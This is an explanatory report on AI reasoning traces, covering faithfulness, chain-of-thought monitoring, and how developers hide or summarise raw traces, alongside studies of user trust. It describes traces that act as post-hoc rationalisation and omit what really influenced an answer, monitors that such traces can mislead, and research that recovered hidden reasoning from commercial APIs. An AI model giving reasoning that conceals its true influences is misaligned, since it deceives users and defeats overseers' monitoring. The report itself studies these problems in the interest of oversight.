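# Displayed AI reasoning as an explanation for users and as evidence for safety monitoring

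## What a reasoning trace is and who reads it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model generates before its final answer, or between its actions when it uses tools to do a task. Most leading AI systems now produce one, and it can run to thousands of words for a hard question. A user may read it to find out why the system gave its answer. A safety researcher, or a second model that the researcher uses, searches it for signs that the system is cheating on a task or misleading someone. An investigator may want it as a record after an accident, and a regulator may ask what that record proves.

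All of these readers use text written for another purpose. Developers got models to write traces because doing so helped the models solve harder problems.

### How a model writes, and why writing helps

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end. The model produces its reasoning and its answer in this same way. The reasoning trace is the earlier part of the output, and the model computes its answer from the question and the trace together.

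Nearly all such models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, and each run passes through the stack once. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence for each token, whether the question is about the capital of France or a proof in number theory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit in terms of search. Searching for a solution means choosing each step based on the last and stopping when the goal is reached, and a single pass through a fixed stack cannot keep doing this for as long as the problem requires.

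Writing out intermediate steps helps a model avoid the limit. Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answers immediately must subtract and add in one pass, but if it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 is already in its input when it adds the 6.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general version of this. Without intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that very shallow circuits of simple logic gates can compute. With T intermediate tokens (and internal vectors that grow slowly with the length of the input), it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. For example, working out the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps lies outside AC⁰, but a model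 that writes down the order after every swap needs only the last order and the next swap at each step. The theorem concerns what some setting of the network's weights could achieve, and training may not find that setting. It also holds whether or not the intermediate tokens would make sense to a person.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the trace as working memory. Information in a transformer moves upward through the layers, so a high layer's result can get back to a low layer only if the model writes a token and reads it in again. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Korbak et al. expect that text to be readable by default, because models learn from human writing before they learn to reason at length, but they allow that a model could come to use words with meanings no reader could decode.

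### From prompting trick to training method

The technique began as a way of phrasing requests. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before a question, each with its intermediate steps written out, and the model continued in the same style without any change to its weights. The paper lists extra computation for harder problems as the method's first attraction and an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour as its second, with the caveat that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. The name reflects this order of priorities. Wei and colleagues preferred "chain of thought" partly because the steps come before the answer, whereas explanations usually come after it.

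Later in 2022 another group replaced the worked examples with an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described it as a specialised extension of the step-by-step instruction. The new element was reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* credited for o1's abilities. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, something scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

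OpenAI gave little detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published a recipe. For each question its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, generated 16 attempts. A simple program checked each final answer, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code it contained, and a second reward of equal weight went to attempts that put their reasoning between the designated markers. The procedure then compared each attempt with its siblings:

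advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer, then, ignoring the formatting reward, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts, including the reasoning tokens, and lowers it for those in the wrong attempts. A step that led to the right answer becomes more likely, but so does a muddled or irrelevant step that happened to come before one.

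DeepSeek-AI placed no other constraint on the reasoning at this stage. R1-Zero's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so when DeepSeek-AI trained the finished model, R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language to make the traces easier to read. Neither this reward nor any other used for the mathematics and coding problems helps make a trace an accurate account of where the answer came from.

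Training favors traces that help produce correct answers, and whether a trace also explains its answer has to be checked case by case. The field's vocabulary can obscure this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written for policymakers, defines chains of thought as the "intermediate explanations" a system goes through while solving a problem. The phrase is natural, since traces are full of "because" and "therefore".

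### What a reader may be given

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A doctor pastes a multiple-choice question into an AI system, asking which of four drugs, A to D, is safest for a patient with failing kidneys. The prompt includes a note above the question that a senior colleague favours C. The model answers C. Its trace compares how the body clears each drug, rules out the alternatives on pharmacological grounds and concludes that C is safest, but it never mentions the note. The example leaves open whether C is correct.

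Researchers use similar prompts. For example, in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) attribute a wrong option to "a Stanford professor" and examine how the model responds. They also sort the material that a reader might receive into four tiers, by how far it is from the model's computation.

| Tier | Material | In the case of the colleague's note |
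|---|---|---|
| I | Internal activations: the numbers the network computes at each layer for each token | Patterns that may register the note and the letter C, open only to someone who can run and inspect the model itself |
| II | Raw trace: the reasoning exactly as generated | Several hundred words on the four drugs, with doubts and false starts |
| III | Processed trace: a summarised, filtered or compressed version | A few sentences saying that the system compared clearance and ruled out A, B and D |
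| IV | User-facing explanation: the account in the final answer or report | "C is the safest choice because it does not depend on the kidneys" |

Developers differ in which of these they show. The reasoning shown in a chat window may come from tier II or tier III, and users often cannot tell which.

Information can be lost or added at every step down the table. Much is lost between the activations and the raw trace, because the model computes thousands of numbers for each token, but the token is a single item from a list. The note could shift those numbers towards C throughout the trace without ever making "colleague" a likely next word. The text may also contain reasons that played no part in producing the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that are functionally part of the computation from traces that serve mainly as post-hoc rationalisation,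 meaning they justify an answer already determined by other causes.

A summary can strip out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose the doctor's raw trace leans towards B for a paragraph, then swings back to C without giving a reason. A suspicious reader would most want to see that swing, but a summary that lists the grounds for C would leave it out. A summariser could also drop the raw trace's mention of the note. Someone who has only the summary can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

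The user-facing explanation is even further removed from the original reasoning, since it may aim to be clear, to comply with the developer's policies or to persuade the reader. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on tiers I and II. For the later tiers, they argue about what rewriting can do but don't measure how often summaries mislead.

### Four questions about one trace

Give the doctor's raw trace to four readers, and each will want to know something different about it.

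The doctor wants to know why the system chose C. What the doctor can judge directly is narrower: whether the trace is possible to follow. This is legibility. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade it from 0 for gibberish, or for text in a language other than the user's, to 4 for text that is easy to follow throughout. A confused or mistaken trace can still score 4 as long as a person can see what it is doing. They grade separately for coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that a reader would need to arrive at the same output. The trace about the four drugs could get full marks on both scales. Its pharmacology may be quite enough to take a reader from the question to C, and coverage asks only whether the stated reasons suffice, so the missing note costs it nothing. (Some researchers use "legibility"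 for other readers too: Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ask how well a trace serves a weaker model.)

A pharmacist checking the steps asks instead whether the kidneys clear drug B and, if so, whether that rules it out for this patient. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the field and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A step can fail even if nothing in it is false. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) gives the example of a solution that adds 42 to 16 when nothing earlier accounts for the 42. The pharmacist needs reference works but no access to the model, and can ignore the colleague's note. If every step holds up, the doctor has good reason to prescribe C, however the model arrived at it. But this doesn't show that the system would have resisted a colleague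 who favoured the wrong drug.

That is a question of faithfulness, or whether the trace reflects the computation and the influences that produced the answer, and reading the trace alone will not settle it. The same words could have come about in at least three ways. The note may have had no effect, and the model reached its answer by comparing the drugs. The note may have fixed the answer before the model wrote anything, so that the comparison made no difference. Or the note may have acted through the comparison, by making the model look harder for faults in A, B and D than in C, in which case the pharmacology did lead to the answer but the note influenced how the model assessed it. Nwadike and colleagues report an argument along these lines, that an unmentioned hint can still act through the reasoning, so a test that counts only explicit mentions confuses whether the hint influenced the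 answer with whether the trace mentions it.

To test for causation, researchers therefore intervene. In one experiment, they delete the note and rerun the question many times, because tokens are chosen partly by chance, to see whether C becomes rarer. In another, they leave the note in place but change the trace, for example by reversing the claim about how the body clears drug B, and let the model continue from there. If the answer depends on the steps, changing a step that matters should change the answer in a predictable way. Deleting the note tests whether it had an influence, while editing the trace tests whether the steps did, and both tests can come out positive. Li and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the activations must encode what a step states and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. Meeting this standard requires access to tier I, which outsiders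 seldom have for the leading commercial models.

The last reader is a monitor, a person or more often a model that reads traces, actions or both to detect a stated behaviour. Here it might check whether the colleague's note changed the answer. When OpenAI announced o1, it said monitoring held promise if the trace was "faithful and legible". Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully read a model's internal computation as reasoning. Much recent work measures the monitor's success instead. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The experimenter chooses the property, and the same trace might be useless for detecting deference to a colleague but excellent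 for detecting a plan to falsify a prescription.

A single trace therefore cannot be shown to be monitorable by itself. Li and colleagues require the monitor to beat a baseline on unseen cases. If notes like this one swayed 10 answers in 100, a monitor that cleared every answer would be right 90 times but would miss all 10 swayed answers.

A monitor's inputs matter as much as its capability. A monitor that sees only the trace about the four drugs has no evidence of the note, because the trace does not mention it. If the monitor also sees the doctor's full question, it can detect that the answer matches the colleague's preference and flag the case for review, but it could have done that from the question and answer alone. The trace's value for monitoring is therefore only its uplift, the gain in detection when a monitor reads the trace in addition to what the system did. In the doctor's case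 the uplift may be zero, and it could be negative if several hundred words of sound pharmacology lead the monitor to let the answer through.

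## How developers decide what reasoning users see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold their leading models' raw reasoning traces as of late 2026, so few people outside these companies can use the traces for monitoring. Users and paying customers may get a reasoning summary, a short status note or nothing.

### From the model to the screen

Suppose the doctor asks the question through an application that the hospital bought from a software firm. The firm does not run the model, so its application sends the question to the model developer's API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program uses another) and receives a response.

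The model writes the trace and then the answer on the developer's servers, and software separates the two. A filter may then remove part of the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for API customers, describes "redacted" blocks, which give the customer encrypted data instead of readable text where the company has removed reasoning for safety.

A second model then condenses the trace. Anthropic uses a different model from the one the customer requested, and can show the summary piece by piece while the reasoning continues. The reasoning model never receives the summary, so if the doctor asks about a sentence in it, the doctor and the model are working from different texts.

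The software firm makes the last choice. It can show the summary, put it behind a button or throw it away.

A model that uses tools stops whenever it calls one, for instance to look up the patient's kidney function, and starts a new run when the result arrives. It keeps no memory between runs, so it loses its plan unless the new input includes its earlier reasoning. Some customers keep the conversation on their own systems because they don't want the developer to retain any data. Developers may therefore send the raw trace to the customer's application in encrypted form. The application stores the encrypted trace and returns it with the next request, and the developer's server decrypts it and puts it back into the model's input.

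Anthropic calls this block a signature, OpenAI calls it encrypted content, and Google's *Gemini thinking* guide calls it a thought signature. With Anthropic's models, the hospital could store a complete copy of the reasoning about its patient but be unable to read any of it.

### How the raw trace went out of view

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published the full reasoning traces for a few showcase problems and hid all the others. OpenAI said a hidden trace might let it monitor a model, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user. The company said monitoring would work only if the model could write freely, so it could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. Without that training, the trace might contain material that OpenAI did not want users to see. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged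 that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and to partly make up for them, it trained the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer and showed users a model-written summary. According to the 2025 essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, API customers paid for every reasoning token but at first did not get even the summary.

DeepSeek took the opposite course with R1 and showed the whole trace to everyone. The essay describes this as a hugely popular feature that put pressure on Western developers to follow. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full reasoning, as AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Claude.)

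Anthropic began summarising its models' reasoning with Claude 4, and its two descriptions of the change are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different products. According to the system card, the safety report released with the model, a smaller model summarised only the lengthier thought processes, around 5% of the total, and users saw the vast majority in full. *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's guide for API customers at the time, stated that the API returned a summary of the full thinking process and mentioned no exception for short ones.

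Users could not tell whether they were reading raw or summarised reasoning. The forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, which quotes the system card passage, began when someone asked whether the fluent reasoning on their screen was complete. One commenter guessed that Anthropic still summarised only a small minority of traces. Another pointed out that newer system cards had dropped the 5% statement, and suspected that the company now summarised more traces, perhaps all. A third doubted that a summariser could keep up with text that appeared in real time. Anthropic has since said that API customers never see the raw trace.

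Google's change is less well documented. A commenter in the same thread remembered reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw traces while they were public and finding them unusually well structured, but could no longer check. Google now offers "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

### What developers show in late 2026

The exception is open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run. Whoever runs such a model produces the trace on their own hardware, so the developer cannot hide it. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells firms that build on these models not to show their users the raw trace.

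| Developer | What an API customer gets by default | What the customer can turn on | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The answer and a count of the reasoning tokens | A summary, in some cases only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organisation | Encrypted, for customers who store the conversation themselves |
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | The answer, and reasoning blocks with no text in them | A summary, or (in a beta version) progress notes alone | Encrypted |
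| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | The answer | A summary | Encrypted |
| Open-weight models such as R1 and gpt-oss | The answer and the trace | Whatever the operator builds | Readable by whoever runs the model |

All three companies that hide the trace charge for its full length, whether or not the customer receives a summary. These settings are for API customers, and the doctor does not control them. If two hospitals used the same model through different applications, staff at one might read a page of reasoning while staff at the other saw only the answer, C.

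OpenAI's models do not always return a reasoning summary when a developer requests one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had OpenAI models assess cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three differently worded prompts. The summary came back empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although OpenAI billed for thousands of reasoning tokens on those calls. Developers complained of the same problem in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. A reply on the company's behalf called the omissions "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request gives the model tools. Tools let a model take actions, so o3's summaries were least dependable where customers had most to oversee. The reply added that OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 models.

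Some of the text displayed as reasoning consists of progress updates. Anthropic's recent models can write a note before they use a tool, saying what they have found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these notes as written for the person watching, but the API returns them in the same kind of block as the reasoning. If the customer has turned summaries on, Anthropic summarises both the notes and the reasoning, and nothing in the response distinguishes the two.

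### The reasons for hiding it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning traces are better training material than answers alone because they show the student model every step towards the result. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of building R1 through distillation, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. When OpenAI cited competitive advantage in 2024, Willison took it to mean that the company did not want rivals to train on its models' reasoning. OpenAI is now explicit about this. Its API discards encrypted reasoning that a customer sends back under changed conditions, such as from another organisation, and the company lists this among its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic's stated purpose, "preventing misuse", is vaguer, but on several of its newest models the API may refuse a request to write out the internal reasoning in the answer,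 and it labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction".

Hiding the trace makes copying harder but not impossible. A summary still contains clues to the hidden reasoning, and *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that these clues help a copier. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, reported that the gap closed after the researchers alerted the companies.

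Developers may also withhold reasoning because it contains harmful content. A model may work through dangerous details in its trace before refusing to give them in its answer, so anyone who can read the trace still sees them. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count both this risk and copying by rivals as legitimate reasons for a developer's reluctance to share. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI gave safety as its reason for summarising reasoning. Developers can also hide only part of a trace, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 when it blacked out some passages and returned the rest. This kind of filter will miss some harmful content, and a developer would have to weigh how much it misses against the value of an open trace.

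The gpt-oss guide adds that a raw trace can reveal rules from the operator's instructions. Suppose the software firm has told the model to prefer drugs from one supplier, and the trace quotes that rule before settling on C. The firm would consider this a leak, but for the doctor it is the most useful line in the trace. Hiding the trace puts the operator's interest in confidentiality ahead of the user's interest in an explanation.

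Raw traces can also be hard to read. One commenter in the Claude thread recalled reports of OpenAI's o3 writing phrases such as "disclaim illusion watchers". Most users would probably prefer a few clear sentences. Some applications don't show reasoning at all, and for those Anthropic recommends leaving the text out so that the answer starts to appear sooner. These are good reasons to offer a summary or an empty block, but not to refuse the original to a customer who asks for it.

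OpenAI's argument about monitoring is the last and most interesting of the four, but it has a gap. A developer can show a trace without training on it. Displaying the doctor's trace does not change the model's weights, and DeepSeek could in principle have published every word R1 wrote without ever rewarding tact. The argument also needs the premise that a company whose users can see ugly reasoning will eventually train the model to write more presentable traces. This is plausible, because embarrassing traces would circulate, customers would complain, and users' ratings of a response might reflect the reasoning as well as the answer. Commenters in the Claude thread say that Anthropic put some optimisation pressure on the traces of models before its 4.5 series. That period includes Claude 3.7, whose trace was visible to users, but also models whose reasoning Anthropic summarised, so the history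 does not show that display was the cause.

Summarising offers a way round the problem. The developer can train the summariser to be polite and discreet while leaving the reasoning model's trace alone, so that pressure to look good falls on text that no safety monitor relies on. Whether the developer has in fact left the trace alone is something users cannot check from a summary. (What such pressure does to a trace is a matter for a later section.)

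None of the companies ranks its reasons, but their policies suggest that fear of copying matters most. Harmful content would justify a filter, poor readability would justify a summary alongside the original, and protecting monitoring would justify keeping traces from the general public. Only the fear of copying readily explains why the companies encrypt traces even for a software firm that wants them for testing and would never show them to users. A rival can open an API account as easily as such a firm can, and the developer has trouble telling them apart.

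### What users and developers lose

Objections began with o1. Willison, who builds software on language models, wrote that he was "not at all happy" with the decision to hide its reasoning, because he could no longer use it to interpret what the model had done with a prompt. Developers' own advice supports his objection. Google tells customers to study thought summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts. Anthropic notes that the first few lines of a summary are more detailed on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, which is particularly helpful for writing prompts. Its Mythos Preview model summarises from the first token, so it doesn't provide those more detailed lines.

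Without the raw trace, the software firm whose application keeps recommending C mainly loses a clue about what to test. An engineer reading the trace might find a sentence such as "the senior colleague prefers C" within minutes. Without it, the engineer can still delete the colleague's note and see whether the recommendation changes, which gives better evidence of influence than anything in the trace. But the engineer has to suspect the note first, and a real prompt may contain dozens of things to suspect.

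A customer also loses control over its own records. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to inspect the model's reasoning. He found no text, only a 600-character signature to which Anthropic holds the key. By his account, a customer needed an enterprise agreement to get the full output. Summaries can also stop without notice. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reported that this had happened with Gemini 3 Pro and asked whether the API had changed.

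The loss is larger for oversight. A hospital that wanted to run its own monitor over the model's reasoning could give it only summaries, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance tools, rates customers' ability to monitor OpenAI's models as "structurally limited" for this reason. OpenAI can still run a monitor over the raw traces, which leaves monitoring to the company that sells the model. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes graduated access in response: full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and decision processes that regulators can audit. This would address the worry about harmful content, since none of these readers is the general public, but it would address the worry about copying only if the developer can trust each recipient to keep the traces from rivals.

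### What a summary changes

The most basic change is that summaries are shorter than the reasoning they summarize. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* measured the summaries of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, and estimated the length of each hidden trace from token counts. Among non-empty summaries, the median length was about 592 tokens and the median compression ratio was about 4.2. At those figures, a typical summary condenses a trace of roughly 2,500 tokens.

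One sentence about the senior colleague might take up 20 of those 2,500 tokens, less than 1%. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning. In the doctor's case the key ideas are pharmacological, so a good summariser could cut the remark about the colleague. But that remark matters more than the pharmacology to someone who wants to know whether the note swayed the answer. The summariser could also cut the part of the trace where the model leaned towards drug B before abandoning it.

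Li and colleagues point out that a summary can add unsupported claims, as well as make the reasoning look more coherent. An example in OpenAI's guide shows how hard such additions would be to spot. A model set to low effort is asked, "What is the capital of France?" The summary runs to more than 70 words and describes, in the first person, wanting to be brief and thinking it might be nice to add a hint of Parisian charm. The answer is a single plain sentence. The model may have considered adding charm and decided against it, or the summariser may have invented the thought because it had almost nothing to summarise. Readers can't tell which, and the first-person voice encourages them to believe the words are the model's own.

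Few published studies compare summaries with the raw traces behind them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* declined to score OpenAI's summaries because they are compressed and may be unfaithful, and so are not a reliable basis for assessment. The compression figures for GPT-5.4 mini measure length and don't show what the summaries omit. The public therefore doesn't know how often commercial summaries drop an influence that the raw trace mentions or obscure a reversal in the reasoning.

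The experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could give an open-weight model the doctor's question with the colleague's note several hundred times, have several other models summarise each trace, and count how often a summary omits the note when the trace mentions it. The researcher could also count how often summaries omit a change of direction midway through a trace. The results would apply only to the summarisers tested, and those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use might do better or worse. These companies have the trace behind every summary they produce, so they could run the same comparison on their own systems and publish the rates without releasing any traces.

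## How displayed reasoning affects users' trust and judgement

In most experiments that compare displayed reasoning with a bare answer, people who see the reasoning trust the system more, but they do not reliably get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Nearly all the participants so far have been students or paid online volunteers working on exam questions, puzzles and invented cases. Some of the results are also more favourable to displayed reasoning than the papers' summaries suggest.

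### Trust and calibration

In these experiments, trust means how readily users accept a system's answers or how highly they rate its reliability. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the correctness of the answers. Displaying reasoning can raise trust without changing how well it is calibrated.

Suppose the doctor asks the system 100 questions and it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Seeing only the answers, the doctor accepts 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The other two rows show what might happen when the system displays its reasoning.

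| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | All answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42 | 18 | 60 | 54 |
| Reasoning that persuades | 56 | 24 | 80 | 62 |
| Reasoning that informs | 56 | 9 | 65 | 77 |

Persuasive reasoning makes the doctor more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Correct judgements rise from 54 to 62 in 100, but only because the system is right most of the time, and the doctor accepts six more wrong answers than before. With informative reasoning, overall trust barely changes, yet the doctor catches 21 of the 30 errors instead of 12. If the system were right only half the time, the doctor would make 50 correct judgements in 100 with or without persuasive reasoning.

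An experimenter who tests a mostly accurate system can therefore mistake persuasion for help, which makes some favourable results hard to interpret. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trust evaluation (judging how far one party can rely on another), with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. If the model was usually right, participants could have become much more accurate just by following it.

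People's reported trust in a model can also differ from how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets the claims in a model's answer beside evidence from research papers. The 26 participants reported trusting the model 0.44 standard deviations less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly.

### Judging answers that users cannot check

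People who can solve a problem themselves have little need of the model's reasoning. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore recruited high-school graduates, who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, and gave them problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 were correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

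Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's raw trace, a second model's summary of that trace, a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
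|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | (not asked) |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and post-hoc explanations made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. This is roughly true of the one-sided argument, but not of the raw trace. People who saw the trace accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, but the same share of incorrect ones.

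Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47% in the group that saw no explanation and between 41% and 44% in the other four groups. They attribute the high rate in the no-explanation group to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had limited knowledge too.

Each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgements, and the results section gives no significance tests. The seven-point gap in wrong answers accepted between the bare answer and the two-sided arguments could easily be chance. The gain of nearly 15 points in right answers accepted is less likely to be chance. If anything, the raw trace helped these people modestly.

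### Trust without better performance

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with less encouraging results. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and had 559 people in the United States solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants worked beside a chat window and had to consult the model at least once on every problem. They saw its answer alone, a reasoning summary with the answer, or a full trace followed by a button that revealed the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the models got exactly five of the ten right.

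| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and excitement (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The first two columns give the clearest comparison because GPT-5 produced the answers in both. The summary did not change performance, but it raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations and made the tool considerably more appealing. The researchers had predicted that reasoning in either form would improve scores.

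Participants shown full traces scored about half a standard deviation lower than those shown only the answer, but two other differences between the groups could explain this result. Fernandes and colleagues needed a model whose raw traces they could show, so they used a different model for this group, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but they may write differently and make different kinds of mistake. Participants in this group also had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers intended the button to encourage independent thought, and they argue that if it had any effect, it should have helped. A cleaner test would compare one model's traces with summaries of the same traces.

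No format helped people judge their own performance. Participants in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated the most (by 2.4 problems, compared with 1.7 for the group shown only the answer) because its members did worse without realizing it.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average, confidence was only 5 to 7 points higher on problems they got right than on those they got wrong, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers used these ratings to calculate a Brier score, which treats confidence as a probability and averages its squared distance from the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who rated their confidence at 50 every time would score 0.25. All three groups did worse, averaging 0.29 with the answer alone, 0.30 with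 a summary and 0.34 with a full trace.

People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than other participants did.

### When the user knows something the system does not

A doctor may have examined the patient and noticed something that was left out of the AI's prompt. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested a simple version of this situation with 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted whether new candidates should be hired, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

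In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings of a candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of the candidate's personality fit, which mattered more to the outcome than either of the other ratings. The AI never saw this rating, and the researchers said so explicitly. In each round, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. A third of participants saw none of the AI's reasoning, a third saw a brief version and a third saw a long version.

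Seeing the AI's reasoning made participants more likely to agree with the AI, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. In the second phase, 77.3% of final decisions matched the AI's recommendation when participants saw no reasoning, compared with 81.3% for brief reasoning and 81.7% for long. The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 points among participants who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points among those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 among those who saw long reasoning.

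Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning leads people to use less of their own knowledge. However, part of the smaller gain in accuracy may come from how they measured it. Reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when the AI was the better predictor and following it helped. People who start out more accurate gain less, even if they end up equally accurate. The rise in agreement in the second phase does not depend on that starting point. It is about four decisions in 100, which is small for one doctor but would add up across a hospital.

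### Spotting planted errors

Some researchers put errors into the reasoning and count how many of them readers catch, rather than asking whether people accept wrong answers. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with 800 crowd workers. Each saw one image with a short moral scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or introduced one of three errors: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

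Readers reported an error in 69% of the chains that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the chains without errors, so they probably detected fewer than 39% of the omissions. A contradiction is visible on the page, but to notice an omission a reader has to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

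People who missed the error in a flawed chain trusted it almost as much as a clean one, rating their trust at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for clean chains. Those who caught the error gave 2.0. Omissions are also the most common flaw in practice. Roughly 56% to 68% of the chains examined from six models contained omissions, even though no errors had been planted in them.

The form of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning in six formats: a direct answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote among several chains, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller problems, and a filled-in template. Participants answered questions about which steps mattered, looked for planted errors, and rated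 how much they would rely on each format.

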